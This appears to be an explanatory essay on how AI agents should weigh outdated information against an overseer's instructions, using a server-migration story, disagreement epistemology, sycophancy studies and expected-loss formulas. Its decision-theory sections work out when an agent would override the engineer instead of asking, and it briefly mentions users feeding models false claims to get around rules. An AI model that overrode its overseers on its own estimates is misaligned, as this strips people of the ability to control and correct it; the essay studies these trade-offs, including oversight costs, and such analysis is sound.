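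In one experiment, researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one genuine but outdated document. A Llama model then got 30% of the questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong, with about 50 questions for each. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over what they already knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%, though these partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. Stronger models can be misled too. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

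When Karpathy told Gemini 3 the year, it made the opposite mistake and relied on its training over newer articles. A fixed rule to prefer either documents or training would fail in one of these cases, so the agent has to work out which source still applies.

### Dating each observation

The easiest remedy is to label everything the agent reads with both the time the agent read it and the time the fact was observed. If the agent opened the log at 13:55 and recorded only that time, an 11:30 observation in it would look five minutes old at 14:00.

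Dates take up only a few tokens, but models make poor use of them. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a lookup after various delays, then compared the decisions of 18 models with those answers. Guessing would score 50%. The best score was just over 55% without timestamps and no more than 65% with them. With timestamps, most models repeated more lookups, including unnecessary ones. These models are now old, and extra training on such decisions greatly improved the few small ones that received it.

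Telling a model when information stops being valid works better than only dating the question. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document with a question dated before or after the guidance changed, and the date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, a large Qwen model adapted correctly in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Stating an end date suits laws and policies, which often have an official one. But no one could have put an end date on "B's disk is empty" at 11:30, because no one knew when someone would restore the data.

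### Re-reading before acting

A more reliable procedure is to check again just before an action:

1. List the facts that the action depends on.
2. For each one, find the source closest to the fact itself.
3. Read that source immediately before acting.
4. Afterwards, read back the result to confirm that the action worked.

The weak point is which source the agent checks. If the server agent re-reads the log at 14:00, it will find the same 11:30 entry whether or not the colleague restored B, because the colleague didn't log the work. The agent's copy of the log isn't even stale by Liu and colleagues' definition, since B has changed but the log hasn't.

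The agent can get new evidence by querying B directly, but the choice of query matters. A server with an empty disk may still show as running, and one with all its data may be unreachable. The best test is to request several of the website's pages from B by the route a visitor would use.

Xu and colleagues found that telling agents to read back their results raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. But it also raised model calls per task from about 3 to 6.5 and 10.6, respectively. A notice that the service had been updated added much less work but raised success only from 46% to 50%.

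An agent that can't re-read everything has to choose what to re-check. The method in *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) scores each belief, partly on how old and uncertain it is. The agent re-checks the belief with the highest score if that score passes a threshold and the budget allows.

### Comparing versions before writing

Even if an agent re-reads the data before acting, the data can change between the check and the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a database with sixteen operations, such as deleting files and granting access. When they forced a change at that point, agents that checked first made unsafe changes in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as agents that didn't check. With randomly timed changes, the rate for agents that checked was at most 0.2%, so the delay between checking and acting rarely matters unless changes are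 frequent or the agent is slow to act.

A version check closes the gap for any record that has a version number:

1. The agent reads the record, and the software around it notes the version, say 17.
2. The agent's request to change the record includes that number.
3. The database makes the change only if the version is still 17. The comparison and the change are a single step, so nothing can happen in between.
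4. If the version has moved on, the database rejects the request and the agent has to think again.

*S-Bus* (2026) points out that web software has had a standard way to do this since 1999. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) also returns the current file and a list of changes, so the agent can revise its plan.

The version check takes well under a thousandth of a second, but it blocks a lot of legitimate work. In Zheng and colleagues' main test, it prevented every unsafe change but also stopped the agent after 80% of harmless ones, because a routine audit note raises the version number just as a failed safety test does. Checking the conditions that matter, such as "this file is approved and nobody has deleted it", blocked none of the harmless cases but missed all five dangers that the conditions didn't cover. The version check missed two of those five,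 both involving changes to other records.

The software should keep track of the version number, because models sometimes get it wrong. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Agents tried again 48% of the time when the rejection message included only the fact that the version had changed, compared with 1.6% when it included the failed condition and its current value.

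A version check also can't help if the agent never writes anything. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that reads an outdated ticket and passes its conclusion to another agent without triggering a check. S-Bus is designed to cover more by tracking everything an agent reads, but according to *CoAgent* (2026), it could not detect 74% of the reads in a software-engineering test.

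In the server story, the agent would move the traffic by editing a routing record. Neither the disk replacement nor the restoration changes that record, so its version number would still match and the move would go through. A condition such as "switch only if B is serving the site's pages" would stop the move if B's disk were empty.

### Letting old readings expire

An expiry time limits how long the agent can rely on a reading before checking it again. The limit should depend on the kind of fact, since a share price goes out of date faster than a street address. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (*Caching for the Future*, 2026) built a memory system that uses each memory's type to estimate how quickly it will go out of date.

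Giving stored facts a longer lifetime reduces unnecessary lookups but makes the agent more likely to use outdated ones. No lifetime is safe against sudden change, because a technician can replace a disk a minute after the agent reads its status.

Some systems remove old tool results, which also saves space in the context. The method in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) replaces them with a placeholder that shows which tool the agent used but not what it found. But an old result can become useful again if the agent changes its plan. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that clearing can also remove results that contain decisions, sometimes without notice.

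Deleting the server agent's log entry after two hours would be dangerous. The entry would be gone at 13:30, so at 14:00 the agent would have no reason to question the engineer. If nobody had restored B, the agent would send the site's visitors to an empty disk. Replacing the entry with "B's disk was empty at 11:30; current state unknown" would be safer, because the agent would know what to check.

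## Who should bear the burden of proof?

When the engineer and the agent disagree about server B, someone has to raise the doubt, check it, and justify what happens next. These jobs need different amounts of evidence, and different parties can do them.

An AI needs the least evidence to raise a doubt. A dated log entry that contradicts the instruction is enough, because the engineer can read one sentence in a few seconds, and the website could go down if the AI says nothing. Checking the doubt requires access to a source that can settle the question. The AI needs the most evidence to act on the doubt, because acting on a mistaken one can do harm that raising it can't.

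### Five simple rules and where they fail

*The human is presumed right.* This works well for things the overseer knows best, such as what they want and what they have just done. But if nobody restored B, following this rule sends the site's visitors to an empty disk, even though the agent had read the entry that could have prevented it.

*The later-dated source wins.* This rule favors the 11:30 log entry over the 09:00 report, which is correct if nobody restored B. If the colleague did restore it at 13:30, the older report happens to be right. Dates can also mislead when a newer document repeats older data. A status page generated at 13:45 from the morning's report looks newer than the log but contains no newer observation.

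Seeing something directly makes a report more reliable about that moment, but not about two hours later, so the more direct observer should not always win. The technician saw the empty disk, while the engineer may have only a phone message saying that a colleague has since restored it. In that case the engineer's information is second-hand but more current.

*Whoever can check more easily must check.* This is a better rule, because the agent can request a page from B in a second, while the engineer might have to leave a meeting. But it works only if we compare checks that could change someone's mind. The easiest check may be useless, like rereading a log in which the colleague recorded nothing. If a firewall keeps the agent from reaching B, the engineer's phone call to the colleague may be the only check that could settle the matter.

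*Whoever wants to depart from the instruction must prove that the departure is justified.* This rule preserves the overseer's right to instruct and is a sensible default when the instructed step is easy to undo. But suppose the engineer tells the agent to wipe server A because B now holds a copy of everything, and the agent has good evidence, but not proof, that B is empty. Under this rule, the agent would have to wipe A and might destroy the only copy.

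A better arrangement divides the work. The agent should raise a doubt whenever it has specific, dated evidence, and whoever can most easily reach an informative source should check it. The step that is hardest to undo should need the most justification, even when that step is obeying. The decision stays with the engineer, who can still weigh the evidence, because a burden of proof only determines how much evidence a step needs.

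### When both sides have the same evidence

Philosophers have studied a simpler case, disagreement between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is more tired or more confident than usual. Christensen argues that each should treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

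In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) defended a similar position, the equal weight view, with an argument about a horse race. Two equally good judges watch the race and disagree about who won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of having judged correctly. After a hundred such disagreements, that judge would expect to have been right in about seventy, and would conclude that the other was the worse judge without checking any results. Elga calls this absurd. An AI that assumes it is right whenever it disagrees with its users would similarly conclude, without checking, that they are worse judges than it is.

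Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the original evidence should count for more than this. If one person has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first should hold firm and the second should change. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. It is hard to apply because both people think they read the evidence correctly, but it is a useful warning against compromising when they can still reread it. If the log entry says "disk replaced, sync pending", the engineer and the agent should reread it, and perhaps ask the technician what they meant, before they compare track records.

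The engineer and the agent don't start out as peers, because they have seen different things. Christensen treats such cases as easy. If he vividly remembers having bacon and eggs for breakfast and a friend thinks he had cereal, Christensen has little reason to change his mind, because the friend lacks his evidence. If the friend has more evidence, Christensen should move towards the friend's view. So the engineer and the agent should first tell each other what they have seen, which may resolve much of the disagreement.

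For what remains, under Elga's full version of the equal weight view, a person's confidence that they are right should equal the probability they would have given, before thinking about the disputed question, to being right in a disagreement under these circumstances. That probability need not be 50%, which makes the view more useful than its name suggests. If someone knows that a friend judges badly in hot weather, and would have expected the friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, they should be 80% confident that they are right when one arises.

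A language model tends to judge badly when it answers from its training, without searching, a question about something that changes. When it estimates how likely it is to be right, it also has to leave out the disputed belief. Gemini 3 failed to do this when it used its belief that the year was 2024 to decide that articles from 2025 were fake.

### What Aumann's theorem implies

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, they can't disagree about the probability of an event once their updated probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

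The proof starts with a list of all the ways the world might be. Each person's evidence sorts these cases into groups, and the person can tell which group the true case is in but can't tell apart the cases inside it. Let *P* be the smallest set of cases that is common knowledge to contain the true one. *P* is made up of whole groups from the first person's sorting. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for the event is *q*₁, then it is *q*₁ in each of those groups, so the probability of the event given *P* is also *q*₁. The same reasoning with the second person's groups and probability, *q*₂, shows that the probability of the event given *P* is *q*₂, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

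Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to make two people agree. In one example, there are four equally likely cases, and an event happens in cases 1 and 4. The first person can tell only whether the case is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second can tell only whether it is case 4. If the true case is 1, the first person's probability for the event is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can still disagree because the second person doesn't know that the first knows the 1/3 figure. The second person can't rule out case 3, and in case 3 the first person couldn't rule out case 4, where the second person's probability would be 1.

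Aumann's coin example shows why it is better to exchange evidence than confidence levels. Two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees a toss land heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3. The other sees a different toss land tails and puts it at 1/3. If they know that each saw one toss, they can work out each other's result from the estimates, and both move to 1/2. But someone who has seen three heads and a tail also arrives at 2/3. When neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they may have to compare and revise their estimates several times before they agree.

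Showing each other the tosses is quicker, and it avoids the error that splitting the difference can cause. Suppose one person saw a single head and the other saw one head and three tails. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, and splitting the difference gives 1/2. The pooled tosses, two heads and three tails, give 3/7, or about 0.43.

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem needs but its usual statement leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that each of them updates by the standard rule of probability, knows what they know, and updates only on truths. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions allows two people with the same prior to keep disagreeing openly, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that either side is irrational.

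It is still a reason to look for the assumption that has failed, and each kind of failure calls for a different response.

| What may have failed | In the server story | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They haven't shared all their evidence | The engineer took a phone call and assumes the agent knows about it | Ask what each is relying on |
| They began with different assumptions | The agent thinks technicians always log restorations; the engineer knows that they often don't | Ask how such work usually goes |
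| One of them isn't updating properly | The agent has read that someone restored B, but its plan still treats B as empty | Go through the steps from evidence to conclusion |
| One of them has taken in something false | The monitoring program checked a different machine | Test B itself |
| One of them doubts the other's report | The agent suspects that someone is impersonating the engineer | Confirm the report through another channel |

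### Sycophancy and stubbornness

An AI can put too little or too much of the burden of proof on a person who disagrees with it. A sycophantic model drops a well-supported belief because the person said otherwise, without requiring any evidence. A stubborn model keeps its belief even when it has good evidence against it.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a test that separates the two. The test starts with a question the model answers correctly on its own. It then adds a different answer, which the user asserts without evidence, and a passage that supports a third answer. A model that repeats its original answer counts as stubborn, one that gives the user's answer counts as sycophantic, and one that follows the passage has updated.

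*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) found a failure closer to stubbornness than to sycophancy in how models handle people's false beliefs. It tested 24 models with 13,000 questions, some of which asked a model to acknowledge a belief the speaker had just stated. The right response is to acknowledge the belief whether or not it is true, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), the models tended to correct the fact instead of acknowledging the belief.

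On average, models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. So they could represent a false belief but often failed to do so for the person they were talking to. The server agent needs to be able to represent the engineer's false beliefs, because "the engineer believes B is healthy" can be true when B is not.

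Such a correction is worse when the model is the one with outdated information. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the study's preprint, gives an example in which GPT-4o's older knowledge overrode a user's true and newer belief about Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize.

Results from 2026 suggest that making a model less likely to accept wrong corrections can also make it more likely to reject correct ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When it came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or a tool result, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, so neither a low rate nor a high rate is good in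 itself. The gap between a model's two rates matters more, because it shows how far the model distinguishes a bare assertion from a better source. The gap was six percentage points for Opus 5 and twenty for Sonnet 5.

Training models to resist pressure often causes the same problem, but not always. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B yielded without good reason 32.9 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown good evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both behaviors. Training for both goals at once improved both on three of the four datasets for Llama, but on only one for Qwen3 8B.

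Ma and colleagues also gave each untrained model the same evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's claim. All four models corrected fewer of their mistakes when the evidence came from the user. The correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.7% to 40.0% for Qwen3 8B. An engineer who tells the agent about the 13:30 restoration might therefore do better to paste in the colleague's message than to paraphrase it.

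Other studies show that a model can resist false assertions and still accept corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models' answers about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often but also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 gave in almost as rarely and accepted substantially more. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off between resisting false assertions and accepting corrections depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge with no new information can prompt it to correct itself.

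The content of a challenge also matters. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), when a user disputes a model's short factual answer, almost all of the effect comes from the alternative answer the user names, and saying that the model is wrong adds little. This suggests that an engineer who wants a real second opinion should ask "What state is B in, and how do you know?" without naming the answer they expect.

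### When suspicion is reasonable

A model can reasonably doubt a surprising date or event, because people do give models false dates and invented events, sometimes to get around a rule. A user might claim that a new law makes a forbidden request legal, or that the company approved an exception this morning. A model that believed every such claim would be easy to manipulate.

Researchers also routinely mislead models. The passages in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* are deliberately false. This is a fair way to test whether a model follows its context, but a model that rejects a false passage in favour of its correct answer scores as stubborn. During a conversation, a model may be unable to distinguish surprising but true information from a test.

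This defence supports some suspicions much better than others. A date a year after the training cutoff shouldn't be surprising. A report that US forces have captured a president is more surprising, but believing it long enough to run a search does no harm. Suspicion is most justified when accepting the claim would permit something harmful and the person making it would benefit. If someone tells the agent that policy changed this morning and it should now send customer records to an outside address, that person should have to provide proof, even if they seem to be the overseer.

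In most of these cases, the AI doesn't have to trust either its memory or the person. The system clock can settle the date, several news sites can confirm or refute a raid, and a request to B can show whether it is serving the site's pages. A useful check is independent of what either side already believes. Asking the engineer to repeat the claim or searching the model's own training knowledge fails this test.

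The AI also has to be willing to concede that it was wrong. It can make that easier by deciding in advance what would change its mind. For example, before sending the requests, it could decide to accept that someone has restored B if B returns three current pages.

Independent checks have limits. The AI may lack a tool to reach the source, the person it suspects may control the page it reads, or the answer may arrive too late. Checking B also can't show why the engineer wants the traffic moved. In these cases, the AI can still say what it doesn't know instead of asserting that the person is wrong.

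### Agreement is not accuracy

Talking until both sides agree might seem like an alternative to checking. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues measured both whether two AI agents came to agree and whether they were right. They divided simple computer games, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, between a planner, which sets the next goal, and an actor, which chooses the moves. Each agent reported what it saw in a fixed format, such as whether the square above the player held a box, without seeing the other's report. Software then compared the two reports.

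Two copies of Claude Opus 5 gave conflicting reports about the same picture at 26.5% of handovers, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did so at 41.6%. With a text description instead of a picture, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%.

When the agents' reports conflicted, the software paused the game, showed both agents which facts they disagreed on, and let them discuss and revise their reports. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, 98.0% of Sokoban disagreements ended in agreement. The rate was 90.8% when the software prompted both agents to review their reports without naming the conflict, and 37.7% when only the actor could revise its report.

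More agreement didn't always bring more success. The unspecific review produced agreement more than twice as often as actor-only revision, but the pair solved about the same share of puzzles with each (83.2% and 83.4%). Without any correction, they solved 75.1%. They did best with the full method, solving 86.6% when neither side was presumed right and both knew exactly what was in dispute.

Li and colleagues then compared the agreed facts with the true state of the game. They did this for smaller Qwen3-VL models they had trained to discuss disagreements. The table shows the Sokoban results before and after discussion, as percentages of the paired reports.

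| Planner and actor | Agree and are right | Agree and are wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B and 8B | 72.6 → 77.7 | 6.9 → 9.7 | 20.5 → 12.6 |
| 32B and 32B | 88.7 → 93.5 | 2.7 → 4.0 | 8.6 → 2.5 |
| 32B and 8B | 84.0 → 86.7 | 3.1 → 4.5 | 12.9 → 8.8 |

Discussion increased correct agreement in every row, but it also increased agreement on something false, which accounted for between 21% and 35% of the net fall in disagreement. In those cases, one agent may have talked the other out of a correct reading, and a later observer would see only that the two agreed.

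Accurate information from outside helped more than discussion did. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Li and colleagues supplied the true state of the game. Conflicting reports fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and task success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Real agents rarely have a perfect source like this, but testing B directly comes close for a single fact.

The study's agents saw the same picture at the same moment, so neither had outdated information. The engineer and the server agent have a harder problem. They could discuss B calmly, agree that it is probably fine, and both be wrong because neither has looked at it since 11:30.

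### How much is the AI's confidence worth?

If no check is possible, the engineer may have to decide how far to trust the agent's confidence. A model can be well calibrated in general, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, but badly calibrated on facts that change. Its confidence reflects how strongly the training data supported a claim, and that data doesn't include what happened afterwards.

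A model can make a simple correction for outdated knowledge by multiplying the chance that its belief was true at the cutoff by the chance that nothing has changed since. To use invented figures, suppose a model is 95% sure who ran a company at its cutoff two years ago, and 15% of such posts change hands each year. The chance that the same person is still in charge is about 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 69%. A model that still reports 95% has ignored the chance that the post changed hands after its cutoff.

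Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty can reveal that a fact has changed. Methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier trained to detect changed facts from the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The two kinds of signal were almost unrelated, so a model can contain information that a fact is probably out of date and still answer with full confidence.

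They also simulated a system that could verify only 20% of its answers. Checking the answers where the model was most uncertain about its first token found 45% of the outdated facts, checking the kinds of facts that change most often found 49%, and using the internal classifier found 63%. Random checks would have found about 20%, so the model's uncertainty helped somewhat. But knowing that coaches change more often than company owners, for example, can be at least as useful, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

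A model's statements about its own confidence may be even less informative. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such statements may be learned rhetoric, and that a precise number can lead people to trust it too much. The study excluded claims whose truth changes over time, so even its favourable results wouldn't apply to this problem.

A model's record on recent facts is a better guide. Qian and colleagues found that when GPT-5 said it didn't know an economic figure, its answer was still right 75% of the time for the period its knowledge covered well. For later figures, its answer was right 33% of the time, not far above guessing.

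With a record of how often a model sounds sure when its information is current and when it is outdated, an engineer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much its confidence should count as evidence. Suppose the model sounds sure in 90% of the cases where its information is current and in 80% of those where it is outdated. If the engineer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, hearing the model sound sure raises the chance that its information is current only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. If the model sounded sure in only 20% of the outdated cases, the chance would rise to 82%.

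A useful record of a model's accuracy would cover facts that have changed since its cutoff. Many facts stay the same from one check to the next, so a model can look accurate by repeating old ones. Choosing the option closest to the previous month's figure would have been right for 47% of the numerical facts that Qian and colleagues collected. The record would also separate answers made with a search from those made without one, and start again when the developer replaces the model.

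The AI should judge the engineer's confidence the same way. If engineers who cite the morning report usually don't know about later repairs, a firm "B's fine" adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

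## How can the choice between deferring, flagging and overriding be calculated?

A standard way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the harm of each possible mistake by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the lowest total. This gives the server agent a definite answer, but the answer depends on numbers the agent may estimate badly.

### Horvitz's rule

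Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that had to decide when to offer help. LookOut read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The utilities below are invented to show the method.

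| LookOut's choice | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility is *p* for acting, 0.7 + 0.1*p* for asking, and 1 − 0.6*p* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 43%, asking between 43% and 78%, and acting above 78%.

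These limits change with the situation. An unwanted pop-up does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut needs a higher probability before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so a lower probability is enough.

### A version for outdated instructions

LookOut's user hadn't requested anything, whereas the engineer has given an order. The agent's default is therefore to comply, and its uncertainty is about the facts behind the order. The calculation needs four numbers:

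- *p* is the probability that the instruction rests on an outdated fact that matters.
- *C* is the cost of complying if it does.
- *W* is the cost of overriding a person who was right.
- *a* is the cost of asking, which here means flagging the discrepancy and waiting for a decision.

In this version, complying with a correct instruction or overriding a mistaken one causes no loss, and the overseer's answer is always right. The average loss is then *pC* for complying, (1 − *p*)*W* for overriding, and *a* for asking.

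Asking has a lower expected loss than complying when *a* < *pC*, or *p* > *a*/*C*, and a lower expected loss than overriding when *a* < (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* < 1 − *a*/*W*. So asking is best when *p* lies between *a*/*C* and 1 − *a*/*W*. This range narrows as *a* rises, and shrinks to a single point when *a* = *CW*/(*C* + *W*). If *a* is larger than that, the agent should never ask.

Suppose sending the site's visitors to an empty disk does 100 units of harm, and sending them to a spare server when B was fine does 80. If the engineer is at the keyboard and asking does 2 units of harm, the agent should comply when *p* is below 2%, override when it is above 97.5%, and ask in between. If the engineer would have to leave an important meeting and asking does 30 units of harm, the limits are 30% and 62.5%. Once asking does about 44 units of harm, it is no longer worthwhile at any value of *p*.

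The right value for *p* is 0.67, the agent's estimate of the probability that the engineer is both unaware of the log entry and wrong about B. This is above the 62.5% threshold, so overriding is better than asking, with an expected loss of about 26 compared with 30. The agent's earlier estimate of 0.89, which it reached after the engineer cited the 09:00 report, would also favor overriding, but it would put the expected loss at about 9, roughly a third of the correct figure.

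The same arithmetic gives the value of an answer. At 0.67, the agent's best choice without one has an expected loss of 26, so asking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of no more than 26. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this comparison before each question and ask only if the expected improvement exceeded the loss from asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative, such as a fixed number of questions or a confidence threshold, in 18 of 20 conditions.

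A confidence threshold can't replace the other numbers, because the best choice at 0.67 confidence depends on how bad each possible outcome would be. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats Horvitz's rule as one case of a more general result, also warns that a fixed threshold on probability alone may not be optimal.

### Adding a reversible hold

Suppose the agent has a fourth option, which is to leave the traffic on server A for a few minutes while it requests some of the site's pages from server B, at a cost of 5.

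| Option | Expected cost at *p* = 0.67 | Expected cost at *p* = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 67 | 89 |
| Ask, if the engineer is in a meeting | 30 | 30 |
| Override | 26 | 9 |
| Hold and check B | 5 | 5 |

Holding for a check beats overriding until the agent is about 94% sure. The check will push the agent's probability close to 0 or close to 1, but the average of the possible results is still 0.67. The check is valuable because the agent can choose differently depending on the result. Nadeem Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, compares this to a stock option, which has value even when nobody can predict which way the price will move.

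The check doesn't need to be perfect. At 0.67, a hold costing 5 is worthwhile if it has at least about a one-in-five chance of settling the question, because 5 is about a fifth of 26, the expected cost of overriding. Rereading the log has almost no chance of settling it, so it doesn't justify a hold. If there is a 10% chance that A will fail during the check, at a cost of 100, the expected cost of the hold rises from 5 to 15. Holding is then still better than overriding at 0.67, but worse at 0.89.

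Sometimes the easiest way for an agent to check an instruction is to start carrying it out. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that when users could easily correct an assistant after it acted, asking beforehand often added nothing. The server agent could send 1% of visitors to B and watch for errors. If that causes a loss of 3 when B is empty, and the probability that B is empty is 0.67, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the loss from the hold. Horvitz's principle of "doing less" under uncertainty is similar. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. This approach doesn't help with steps that can't be tried partially and undone, such as wiping a server that holds the only copy of its data.

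### When the probability is wrong

Suppose the engineer is at the keyboard, asking carries a loss of 2, and the agent is 98% sure that the instruction rests on an outdated fact. That is just above the 97.5% limit, so the agent overrides, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 80, or 1.6, which is 0.4 less than asking. But if the agent is right only 80% of the time when it reports 98%, the real expected loss is 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is 14 more than asking.

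Overconfidence is especially harmful here because the agent overrides only when its estimate is very high, so its overrides will include a large share of the cases in which it has overestimated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a more general result for a model that must either act or pass the decision to a person. The best limit has the same form as 1 − *a*/*W*, and the expected loss rises as the model's estimates become more biased in either direction.

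They also tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but their behaviour implied estimates of 76% to 97%. The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting. GPT-5 mini acted more often than not once its accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5 nano needed about 91%. Nobody had set these thresholds, and neither model size nor architecture predicted them.

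Training on worked calculations fixed Qwen3.5-9B's arithmetic. When a wrong action counted as four times worse than asking, the untrained model chose correctly 62% of the time. After training, it chose correctly in every test but one borderline case, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But the prompts stated how accurate its predictions were likely to be. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, which the server agent also lacks, the model used a made-up one and its score fell to about 84%.

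A model can also have a reasonable estimate and act against it. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 percentage points and their decisions by 48. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes the opposite fault in a poker agent, which correctly worked out that its own rule called for a raise, then decided that its hand had only "marginal strength" and didn't raise. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced such lapses but didn't end them. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

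### What an override costs beyond the task

An engineer who finds that the agent ignored a correct instruction may start to double-check everything it does, or stop using it. If *W* covers only the trouble on the website, it leaves out these effects. Raising *W* from 80 to 400 to include them would lift the upper limit from 62.5% to 92.5% when the loss from asking is 30, so the agent would ask at both 0.67 and 0.89.

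Some of the damage occurs even when the agent is right, because the engineer can no longer assume that an order to move traffic, or to stop, will have its normal effect. If *T* is the loss from weakened oversight that every override causes, the expected loss from overriding becomes (1 − *p*)*W* + *T*, and the upper limit becomes 1 − (*a* − *T*)/*W*. Once *T* is at least as large as *a*, the limit reaches 100%, and no amount of confidence makes overriding better than asking. When the engineer is at the keyboard, *a* is 2, so this happens once *T* reaches 2.

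It is hard to say how large *T* should be. A small *T* leaves out how much people rely on being able to stop a machine, which the off-switch game models formally. If *T* is enormous, the agent will let almost any disaster happen when it can't ask. Silent compliance can also reduce trust, and *C* should include that loss, because an engineer who discovers that the agent had read the 11:30 entry and said nothing will be just as wary afterwards.

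### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), splits the burden of asking into interrupting the person, taking up their time with an answer, and delaying the task. These don't always occur together. While an agent waits for a reply, it can do work that doesn't depend on the answer and keep looking for the answer itself. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question, so the person is interrupted but doesn't have to spend time answering.

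An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the reply can arrive while it is busy. Searching before asking has diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a record of B's restoration exists, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%, because each failure makes it more likely that no record exists.

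If the engineer oversees several agents, a question from one agent also delays the others' questions. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately can always put the questions in the best order, so the server agent can't work out *a* from its own situation alone. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced losses by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The simulations assumed that the person always answers correctly.

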